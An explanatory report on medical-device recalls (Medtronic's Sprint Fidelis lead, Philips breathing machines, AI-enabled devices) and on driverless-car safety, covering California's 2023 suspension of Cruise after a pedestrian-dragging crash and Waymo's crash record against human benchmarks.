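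Many devices take an easier route called *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the statute. The maker must show that the new device is *substantially equivalent* to one already lawfully on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must leave the new device as safe and effective as the old one and raise no new kinds of safety questions. The new device is therefore compared with an older one, while a doctor might compare it with no treatment at all. Makers can often show equivalence with laboratory measurements alone. Philips's sleep machines reached the market this way. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis heart lead fell under the stricter standard, but the FDA approved it as a modification of an earlier lead and did not require a trial in patients.

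The FDA also relies on *post-market surveillance*, which means collecting and analysing reports of harm from products already on sale. When the reports reveal a serious defect, the company usually starts a recall, which can mean removing the product or making a correction, such as a repair, new software, a changed label or closer monitoring of patients. The FDA then grades the recall. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary harm, or serious harm that is unlikely, and Class III covers products that are unlikely to harm anyone.

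Patients can easily misunderstand the word "recall". After the Fidelis recall of 2007, the head of the FDA's device centre told reporters, including Patient Care Online, that it meant nobody should sell the leads. Surgeons were not supposed to remove them.

### Sprint Fidelis

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. Its lead is an insulated wire that runs through a vein into the heart. If the metal inside the insulation fractures, the defibrillator may register electrical noise as a dangerous rhythm and repeatedly shock a conscious patient. It may also fail to deliver a shock that the patient needs.

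Medtronic suspended sales of its Fidelis heart leads on October 15, 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000. Its letter to doctors, *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), reported 665 confirmed fractures and five deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely factor. Returned leads suggested that 0.8% failed within 30 months, but remote monitoring of about 25,000 leads gave a figure of 2.3%, so the returns had revealed only about a third of the failures.

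Medtronic's older lead, Sprint Quattro, had a failure rate of 0.9% over the same period. The difference between the two leads was not yet statistically significant, but Medtronic stopped selling Fidelis anyway. Stopping sales was an easy decision because new patients could get a Quattro instead, and they lost almost nothing by avoiding a lead that was probably worse. For patients who already had a Fidelis, Medtronic and its panel of independent physicians advised against removing a working lead except in unusual circumstances.

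The leads kept failing. Medtronic later published its own figures alongside those of independent researchers, three of which appear below.

| Years since implant | Medtronic's monitoring network (21,500 leads) | 11 Canadian centres (3,169 leads) | Six French centres (986 leads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7% failed | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 16.8% | 20.7% |

Medtronic's curve includes only fractures, which may explain part of the gap. Even by the company's figures, the lead was much worse than it had looked in 2007.

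Deaths are harder to count. By March 2009 the FDA had 107 reports alleging that a Fidelis lead had contributed to a death, most of them from relatives or lawyers. The physician panel had reviewed 89 of these reports, and according to Medtronic's *Sprint Fidelis® Model 6949 Lead Performance* (2009), it found 13 deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely factor. Four of these were associated with removing the lead. Thirteen deaths among 268,000 patients is about one in 20,000, but the true figure is probably higher. Bracke and van Gelder (2015) point out in *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* that many defibrillator patients die of their illness, and nobody learns that a lead had failed unless someone checks the device after death.

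### Leaving the lead in or taking it out

Bracke and van Gelder estimated the risk of death indirectly. They assumed that 3% of Fidelis leads fail each year, and about 2% to 3% of typical patients would die in a given year without a working defibrillator. A patient dies only if the lead breaks and the heart then needs a shock before anyone notices the break, so the estimated risk is less than 0.1% a year.

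The same method allows a rough comparison with surgery. Suppose that 10,000 patients have the lead and 2.5% of them need a life-saving shock each year. If every broken lead goes unnoticed for a year, the number of deaths per year is

*10,000 × 0.03 × 0.025 = 7.5*

and if checks find the break after three months, it is about 1.9. For surgery, assume that 0.4% of patients die. This is in line with a Canadian survey, described by DiMarco (2010), in *Management of Recalled ICD Leads*, in which two patients died after 469 operations to remove, replace or supplement Fidelis leads. The replacement can break too, at perhaps 0.8% a year, which is the rate one hospital found for standard leads. The table covers five years, roughly the time until the defibrillator's battery needs replacing.

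| Deaths per 10,000 patients over five years | Break found after three months | Break found after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the Fidelis lead in | 9 | 38 |
| Remove and replace it | 43 | 50 |

Surgery is worse in both columns because nearly all of its risk falls on the first day. The calculation ignores deaths from other causes, which are common among these patients, whose median age at implant was 67 according to Medtronic's *An Illustration of Impact of Current Patient Management Recommendations*. Including those deaths would strengthen the case for leaving the lead alone.

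The result depends on the assumptions. At the French failure rate, about 4.5% a year, leaving the lead in would cause 14 deaths in the first column and 56 in the second, so removal would be slightly safer if breaks went unnoticed for a year. The surgeon's skill matters even more. If only one patient in 1,000 died in surgery, removal would cause about 13 deaths in the first column, close to the 9 from leaving the lead in. Some hospitals may achieve that rate. Medtronic's list includes 349 extractions at five experienced centres, where the only three patients who died had arrived with severe infections.

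*Impact of implanted recalled sprint Fidelis lead on patient mortality* (2011) followed 1,030 patients with Fidelis leads and 1,641 with Quattro leads. Doctors had chosen to watch and wait for most of the Fidelis patients. None of the 85 Fidelis failures led to a death, and survival was similar in the two groups after adjustment for other patient differences. But under the assumptions behind the table, 85 failures would cause only about half a death on average, or two if each went unnoticed for a year, so the study could not have detected a small danger, though it does rule out a large one.

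Unnecessary shocks were more common than deaths. In the studies that Bracke and van Gelder reviewed, shocks affected between 0.7% and 3.6% of patients with Fidelis or another recalled lead. But 7.25% of the Canadian operations had a major complication, usually one that required another operation, so surgery also compares badly on harms other than death. Medtronic also had a much safer remedy in new software that doctors could load into many of the implanted defibrillators without surgery. The company expected it to give 76% of patients with a fractured lead three days' warning before an unnecessary shock.

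Not every patient should necessarily have kept the lead. DiMarco sometimes replaced it in young patients, who might need a defibrillator for decades. Bracke and van Gelder favour adding a new lead when the patient needs a new battery anyway, and leaving the old lead disconnected in the vein. They also recall an earlier scare over the Accufix pacemaker lead, when complications from removing the lead killed more patients than its broken wire did.

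### Fifteen million breathing machines

A breathing machine is easier to take away than a heart lead, but Philips had far more of them to replace. Most were for people with sleep apnoea, whose airway repeatedly collapses at night. These machines blow air through a mask to keep the airway open. A smaller number were ventilators, which some patients need to stay alive.

Philips had lined the machines with polyurethane foam to reduce noise. The foam could crumble, especially in hot and humid conditions or after cleaning with ozone, and users could then inhale black particles or chemicals. *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices* (Belkora, Fields and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 1,300 users, or roughly 0.03%, complained in 2020. Eleven needed treatment for symptoms such as headaches and coughs, and no complaint involved a hospital admission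 or a death.

On June 14, 2021, Philips recalled breathing machines it had made since 2009. The FDA put the recall in Class I and counts 15 million of the machines worldwide. Philips had little data and assumed the worst about the long-term risks, which included cancer. At first it told people with sleep apnoea to stop using their machines. By November, after doctors had objected, it was advising them to consult a physician.

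Philips did not have enough replacements. That September it said the programme would take about 12 months, but according to the FDA (2024), sleep machines were in short supply from September 2021 until July 2023. The agency also corrected the company's claim to have produced 2.46 million replacement machines and repair kits, because the total included kits that Philips had only sent to its own repair centres. Some repairs created new dangers. In certain ventilators the replacement foam could come loose and block the air inlet, and some repaired sleep machines had incorrect serial numbers that could cause them to deliver the wrong treatment. In May 2026, almost five years after the recall, Philips had still not finished with the ventilators (Philips, 2026).

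Philips planned to replace machines in the order people registered them, but the health system for American veterans, which had 725,145 patients with recalled machines, gave priority to those with the greatest clinical need. The first tier included patients with other illnesses and symptoms that might come from the foam, and those whose machines were old or visibly shedding particles. Doctors decided again whether each patient should use the machine, taking the new risk into account. Someone with mild apnoea might stop using the machine for a while, but someone with severe apnoea and heart disease might be safer continuing with the defective one.

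### Harm from the foam and harm from stopping

The most alarming number, in CBS News' *FDA says 561 deaths tied to recalled Philips sleep apnea machines*, is a count of reported deaths, from more than 116,000 reports about the foam. As with RotaShield, the count means little without a background rate. If only 1% of 15 million users died each year from other causes, there would be 150,000 deaths a year. The reports are therefore compatible with the foam having killed nobody or having killed many people whose deaths no one reported.

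Philips commissioned laboratory tests and concluded that its sleep machines were unlikely to cause appreciable harm. In *CDRH Provides Update on Philips June 2021 Recall*, Shuren (2023), writing as head of the FDA's device centre, called these tests inadequate to evaluate the risks fully. Philips, describing the same exchange, emphasises that the FDA considered the tests extensive and did not question their validity. The two accounts are compatible, since valid tests can leave questions open. Philips says the extra tests the FDA requested have confirmed the earlier results for sleep machines, though tests on ventilators continue.

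In February, Philips (2026) cited 13 epidemiological studies, independent of the company, that found no link between such machines and cancer. This is reassuring, though some cancers take longer to appear than the period most researchers have been able to study. Other illnesses have received less attention. *There Was Something in the Air* (Valdes Bracamontes and Dubey, 2025) describes a patient whose lung disease cleared up after they stopped using a recalled machine, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

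The recall discouraged people from using their treatment. *Philips recall cut CPAP use despite TGA advice* (O'Rourke, 2026) reports a study of 368 patients at Austin Health in Melbourne. Australian regulators had urged patients to keep using the machines, but 76% used them less in the six months after the official notice, and average use fell from 5.56 hours a night to 4.23. Some of this decline might have happened anyway, since people get tired of sleeping in a mask. But if the American veterans had reacted the same way, about 550,000 would have used their machines less, compared with roughly 220 who would have complained about foam at the 2020 rate.

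The damage this did is harder to estimate. Untreated apnoea causes daytime sleepiness and raises the risk of accidents, but the long-term benefits of treatment are less certain. MedTech Dive reports one study in which treated patients were 39% more likely to survive. It also reports a government review of 47 studies, which found that the evidence "mostly does not support" a link between treatment and long-term health outcomes. People who use a machine every night may also take better care of themselves in other ways, which would make the treatment look more effective than it is.

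So nobody has shown that the recall did more harm than the foam would have done. The original instruction to stop using the machines still looks like a mistake, because it was the same for patients with very different needs, many of whom could not get a replacement.

### The settlement of 2024

On April 9, 2024, a federal court approved a settlement called a consent decree. FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics* sets out the terms. With some exceptions, Philips cannot sell new sleep machines in the United States until it has met the FDA's manufacturing rules and finished replacing, repairing or refunding the recalled machines. It can still supply masks and spare parts to existing users. It can also sell certain machines that the FDA considers medically necessary, but must give up the profits.

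A complete ban would have been simpler but would have left some patients without parts for machines they already had. The timing also helped, because the FDA had taken sleep machines off its shortage list nine months earlier and believed that other manufacturers could meet demand. In 2021 the same restriction would have made the shortage worse.

People whom the machines may have injured had no equivalent of the vaccine compensation program, so they sued. AARC, the professional association for respiratory therapists, lists a $1.1 billion settlement in April 2024. Patients with heart leads face a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that many state-law claims cannot proceed if the device went through the FDA's full approval process.

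### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, according to TechTarget. Many of them help doctors interpret scans. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices and found that 60 of them, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

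Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.7. Devices made by publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more devices, so more people can notice faults. The study did not measure how much each product was used, such as how many scans it had read, and it did not count injured patients. A government spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the health department could not confirm the study's numbers, though they came from the FDA's public records.

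Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed 903 devices and again found more recalls where information about clinical studies was missing. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated 3.3 times the risk of recall, but this result is much less certain because the interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7.

Software also changes after it goes on sale and, as with driverless cars, one update can fix or break every copy. To avoid reviewing each update separately, the FDA lets companies submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the data and tests the company will use to check them, and the risks they might create. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. For example,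 a company might retrain its X-ray software for a new type of scanner and release the update only if it detects at least as many tumours as before without raising more false alarms. The company would generally have to apply to the FDA again if it wanted the software to diagnose a different disease.

### Whether weakly tested devices should get in

Critics say that the FDA is careful about withdrawing devices because it was not careful enough about letting them onto the market. The Fidelis lead supports this criticism. Distinguishing a failure rate of 2.3% from one of 0.9% would have taken a trial of about 2,500 patients over 30 months. Medtronic instead discovered the problem after putting the lead on sale, and by the time it stopped selling it, the lead was in more than a hundred times as many people as the trial would have needed.

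Defenders of the present system reply that long trials keep useful devices from patients, some of whom may die waiting, and that most trials would miss rare defects anyway. They are right about rare defects, as RotaShield showed, but the harm from delay depends on what else is available. Patients who needed a defibrillator in 2004 could have had an older lead, so a delay would have done them little harm. The same is often true of 510(k) devices, since each must resemble something already on sale. Delay would matter more for AI software that reads scans in a hospital with too few specialists, even if another hospital already has a similar product.

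Testing such software need not take years, however. In the study by Lee and colleagues, recalled devices that had been through a prospective trial averaged 2.0 recalls, those tested only on existing patient data averaged 1.9, and those with no reported validation averaged 3.4. This is weak evidence, since it covers only 60 recalled devices, but it suggests that fairly cheap tests on old scans could prevent many of the problems. Lee and colleagues also propose temporary clearances that lapse unless the company produces confirmatory data. This would suit software better than implants, because a hospital can stop using a program without operating on patients. The hospital would still need another way to read the scans.

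## The suspension of Cruise in 2023

Software is easier to withdraw than an implant. On October 24, 2023, California took the whole driverless taxi fleet of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), off its roads in a day. Three weeks earlier, one of the taxis had run over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. She survived with severe injuries.

### The crash of October 2

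Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a regulatory filing.

At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. As both cars pulled away on green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

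| Seconds | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her, then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
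| +1.8 | It stops, and sets off again a twentieth of a second later | 0 mph |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet | up to 7.7 mph on the way |

Exponent judged that a reasonable human in the robotaxi's place would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and the car then needed just over a second to stop. Stopping would have taken a human driver at least 3.1 seconds, but the Nissan struck her only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. A computer should react faster, and Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had begun to brake as she landed, but it braked half a second later. Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" her, but the collision was probably unavoidable only for a human driver.

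Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, puts more of the blame on the robotaxi in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He points out that it more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A human driver who obeyed that law might have avoided her, though the Nissan's driver did not slow down either.

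There is no such doubt about the dragging. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but it didn't recognise this because of an error in its map. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, when the car was already moving. It stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, and it never detected that a person was underneath.

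*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car could have avoided the dragging entirely by waiting for remote staff to confirm that it could move. But waiting cars can block traffic, as Waymo's did at intersections while they waited for remote staff during the 2025 power cut. Cruise's cars had been heavily criticized for blocking traffic, and Koopman suggests that this may have led its engineers to make them clear the road quickly. A blocked road is still usually a much smaller harm than a dragged pedestrian, so waiting is the better rule after a collision.

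### Cruise's safety record

The next day, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record, in effect applying the net-safety argument. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman mentions Cruise's claims of "dramatically lower crash rates" than human ride-hail drivers. Cruise also said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. One injury in that distance is weak evidence of the true rate, which could be anywhere between one per 900,000 miles and one per 200 million at 95% confidence. The record was even weaker evidence about deaths, since average American drivers would cause only 0.05 deaths in five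 million miles. Minor collisions are common enough to compare after fewer miles, but a low rate of them doesn't show that a car will behave sensibly after a serious one.

Even an excellent safety record would have been a poor reason to keep the cars on the road that week. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles for this defect, so it was a common-cause failure, and any of them that knocked someone down might have dragged that person too. A pause would have given up almost no safety benefit. Even if the fleet had driven all of its five million miles in the previous year, three weeks of driving would come to about 290,000 miles, over which human drivers would cause roughly 0.003 deaths.

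### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. By the time Cruise met with officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) at 11:30, more than 100 employees had received this information. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging at the meeting.

Cruise's staff later said they had meant to play a 45-second video without explaining what it showed. Most of them remembered playing it, though the internet connection kept failing. The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. One Cruise employee agreed with the DMV, and a search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Some evidence supports Cruise's version. When Cruise showed the DMV a different video on October 13, an official reportedly asked for the nine-camera view they had seen before, and the 45-second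 video had nine camera views.

Cruise's silence about the dragging matters more than which video it played. City officials who watched the full video that afternoon, without interruptions, noticed the car's second movement and asked about it. Two employees told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed. Journalists saw only a clip without the dragging, and Cruise kept telling them that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately", even after its communications staff knew this was false.

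Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". It found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise meant to mislead regulators. It noted that Cruise had sent the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, on the same day, which suggests it was not trying to hide anything. But Cruise was the firm's client, and the lawyers did not interview any regulators. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and the company later admitted to a crime over its reporting.

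### California's power to suspend

Under section 228.20 of title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, the DMV normally had to give a company 30 days' notice before suspending its permit to deploy driverless cars. The department could act immediately in six situations, including unsafe performance and misrepresentation. A similar section covered permits for testing. Cruise held both kinds of permit, and the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds for suspending each.

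| Permit | Ground concerning the cars | Ground concerning the company |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The vehicles are not safe for the public's operation | The company misrepresented safety information |
| Driverless testing | Its practices require immediate suspension for public safety | Its acts or omissions make testing an unreasonable risk |

The DMV wrote in its suspension order that Cruise, by not disclosing that its car had dragged a pedestrian, had made it harder to evaluate the cars in time and so had put the public at risk.

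None of the four grounds involves a comparison with human drivers, so Cruise's crash rate was not a formal factor in the decision. A company could halve injuries on the road and still lose its permit if its cars were dangerous in one situation. This is defensible when engineers can fix the fault quickly, as they could here. If a fault took years to fix, the same rule could lead to more deaths, because regulators could suspend the permit without considering the crashes that the cars would have prevented.

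The suspension had no end date, though Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Quinn Emanuel lists eight things the DMV demanded before it would consider reinstatement. Five concerned the cars and Cruise's safety procedures, including an analysis of the crash and proof that any changes worked. The other three concerned information, including an explanation of why Cruise had not at first shared complete data.

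### Fines and closure

Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. By November 2 it had developed a software update that would have kept the car still after the collision. Vogt resigned, other executives left, and in December the company cut 24% of its workforce.

Regulators later fined Cruise. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, accused the company of withholding information. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible penalty of $1.5 million and offered $75,000. The commission and Cruise settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year’s pedestrian crash* (2024) reports that NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports.

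In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, had charged it with doing so to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation. This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more generous finding. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024), under which prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms.

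These three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a GM subsidiary, and all were for what Cruise had reported or failed to report. Losing its driverless service did far more damage. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), and GM now uses the technology in its driver-assistance system.

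### Koopman's crash-by-crash test

Koopman thinks a good average safety record would not have saved Cruise. In his view, people who read about a crash ask whether they would have avoided it. Most drivers believe they are better than average, so they compare the self-driving car with an imagined good driver. They also give it no credit for the crashes it prevented, since those never make the news.

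The industry prefers a test called *positive risk balance*, which requires an automated vehicle to cause less harm overall than human driving. Koopman considers this necessary and has proposed wider criteria with the legal scholar William Widen, but he doubts that passing the test will win over the public. He imagines robotaxis cutting American road deaths from 40,000 to 40, all of them horrific and none of them deaths a human driver would have caused, and suggests that the public might still reject the cars. But he allows that people may become more forgiving if the cars prove ten or a hundred times safer.

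Koopman applies the test to five things the robotaxi did wrong in San Francisco. It sped up towards a pedestrian, ignored the collision in the next lane, braked late, failed to call the emergency services, and dragged the pedestrian. Human drivers might well do any of the first four. He guesses readers will find the fifth hardest to forgive.

Koopman's forecast is plausible, but he supports it with examples, not a survey. The early news coverage also complicates it. The first articles blamed the robotaxi without mentioning the Nissan, and *Forbes* did not report the dragging until October 6. By then Cruise was complaining that it was "under siege" from the press. People were condemning the car for a collision that a human had started and that most of them could not have avoided. If Koopman is right about how people judge, they were judging the crash as the first articles described it.

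### The crash or the silence

In his essay, Koopman sets aside Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging so that he can consider the crash alone. He gives that failure much more weight in his earlier paper, where he says it was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down.

The DMV's behaviour supports this rival explanation. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency vehicles and one had collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger, the DMV could have suspended the company. Instead, it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. The DMV had the full video by October 13 but left the cars on the road for another eleven days, which would be strange if it saw them as an immediate danger. During those days, its officials told Cruise that they felt misled.

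Pony.ai, by contrast, apparently lost its permit because of a fault in the car alone. In 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign after a rounding error shut down the driving software, and the DMV quickly withdrew the permit. The California State Assembly's account mentions no injury and no dispute over disclosure.

Cruise would probably have faced some restriction even if it had described the dragging on the first morning, because the crash was much worse than those in August and the defect was in every car. But a fix was ready a month later, so if Cruise had been honest, it might have been back on the road fairly soon. Cruise's silence better explains why the DMV was so angry, and probably why the company found it so hard to return.

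The silence also made Cruise's safety statistics less credible. Regulators depend on companies for much of the data in a net-safety argument. If a company leaves out the worst part of the most serious crash in its history, regulators have good reason to wonder whether the data from the rest of its five million miles is complete.

California changed its rules in April 2026. The DMV can now order a company to reduce its fleet, restrict where and when the cars drive, or put a person in each car. Companies must also send the DMV crash reports for deployed cars, which the old rules required only for cars in testing. The DMV may still revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define, according to Inside Global Tech.

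## Waymo's crash record and its 2026 freeway ban

Cruise had driven only about five million miles when California suspended it. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. California still barred them from freeways on November 11, as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

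### The record to June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It includes crashes no matter who caused them, and counts injuries to anyone involved. Some of the counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
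| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Cyclists benefited slightly more than road users in general, so there is no sign here that driverless cars reduce total harm at cyclists' expense, as critics had worried they might.

The largest reduction was at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles and Waymo had 15. The smallest reduction, 48%, was in rear-end crashes, which now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of these, the Waymo is probably the car in front. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from all driverless operators and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles struck driverless cars about eight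 times as often as driverless cars struck other vehicles.

### How the human benchmark works

The 82% depends on how Waymo's researchers estimated the 1,024 injury crashes. They start with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leave out freeways, and divide by the miles people drove there. They also count each vehicle in a crash, rather than each crash. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but counting crashes would make it look twice as dangerous.

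The researchers then weight the human benchmark toward the parts of each county where Waymo drives most. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%) mainly because the estimated human risk is higher in San Francisco.

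Crash risk also depends on the time of day, which Waymo's main comparison does not adjust for. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, describes a peer-reviewed study that does. Over 127 million miles, matched by place, day and hour, Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 53% of that reduction came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Human drivers crash much more often overnight, and Waymo drives about four times as large a share of its miles then as people do, so ignoring the hour probably makes Waymo look worse than it is. However, some late-night passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver, and Waymo says it has no public data for comparing itself with taxis.

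Waymo also raises its injury benchmark to account for crashes that police never hear about. It relies on NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which implies that the true number is about 47% higher than the number in police records. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

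A harder objection is that many Waymos are empty, and an empty car has no occupant to injure. Jang found nobody inside in 52% of driverless crashes. Among crashes serious enough to compare, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless ones, 44% of the driverless ones with a passenger, and 66% of the human ones. If every Waymo had been carrying a passenger and injury crashes had risen in the same proportion, there would have been about 285 instead of 183, which is still 72% below the human benchmark. Dropping the under-reporting correction as well lowers the reduction to 59%. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes also fell by 82%. This is a good reply, and injuries avoided because a car was empty still count in the net-safety argument.

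However, empty cars add miles. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its cars increased the number of crashes. This understates its case, because a car with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile could drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced and still be in fewer injury crashes.

The confidence intervals are wider for rarer crashes. If we treat the human benchmark as exact, the 183 injury crashes are consistent with a true reduction of 79% to 85%, and the three serious-injury crashes with a reduction of 85% to 99%. These ranges account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark, and Waymo admits that it cannot easily put an interval on the under-reporting estimate.

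### A check by the insurers' institute

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, handled under-reporting differently. For *Rise of the machines*, they read the written account of each driverless crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a well-known company's name. Only 22% of the crashes met this test. They then compared the Waymo crashes among these with ordinary police data.

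By this method, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an 81% lower rate of injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. For all crashes, Waymo's rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, though it drove few miles there. The San Francisco result is probably weaker partly because IIHS averaged human driving over the whole urban area, including places much quieter than those where Waymo's cars mostly drive.

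IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage and the written accounts. Jang found that the accounts often leave things out. In 46% of the crashes where another field in the report named a police agency, the account did not mention one. Even if IIHS missed half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes, the true number would be 128 in 50 million miles, more than a third below the human rate.

### How many miles a comparison of deaths needs

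*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the American traffic death rate in 2022 as 1.34 per 100 million miles, or about one death every 75 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused between three and four deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

If human drivers cause *d* deaths per mile, a fleet exactly as dangerous has a probability of *e^(−dm)* of driving *m* miles without a death. For this probability to fall to 5%, the fleet must drive

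*m = ln(20) / d ≈ 3 / d*

which is 224 million miles at the 2022 rate. RAND's earlier figure of 275 million used a lower death rate. Waymo has now passed the 224 million mark, but the formula applies only to a record without deaths. One death raises the distance to 354 million miles and two raise it to 470 million.

Waymo does not publish deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistical comparison of them. It includes them in its serious-injury category, so the comparison for that category contains at most three fatal crashes. With so few, Waymo's risk of a fatal crash could be far below that of human drivers or about as high.

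How much farther Waymo has to drive depends on how safe its cars really are. The table gives the distance at which they would have at least an 80% chance of passing the same statistical test. The last column uses the four million miles a week Waymo reported driving earlier in 2026.

| True risk of death, compared with human drivers | Total miles needed | Further driving after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
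| 80% lower | 470 million | 1 year |
| 50% lower | 1.5 billion | 6 years |
| 20% lower | 10 billion | 50 years |
| 10% lower | 44 billion | 200 years |

A growing fleet would collect enough data sooner, but no single company could realistically confirm from deaths alone that its cars met the 10% threshold in RAND's model. A large safety advantage could become detectable within a year or two.

The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for particular cities. According to Awan, human drivers on surface streets in Memphis have 8.4 times the fatal-crash rate of those in Boston, and across the 50 largest urban areas, surface streets are 2.3 times as deadly per mile as freeways. Waymo has therefore published local fatal-crash rates in advance, which will at least prevent it from choosing a flattering benchmark later.

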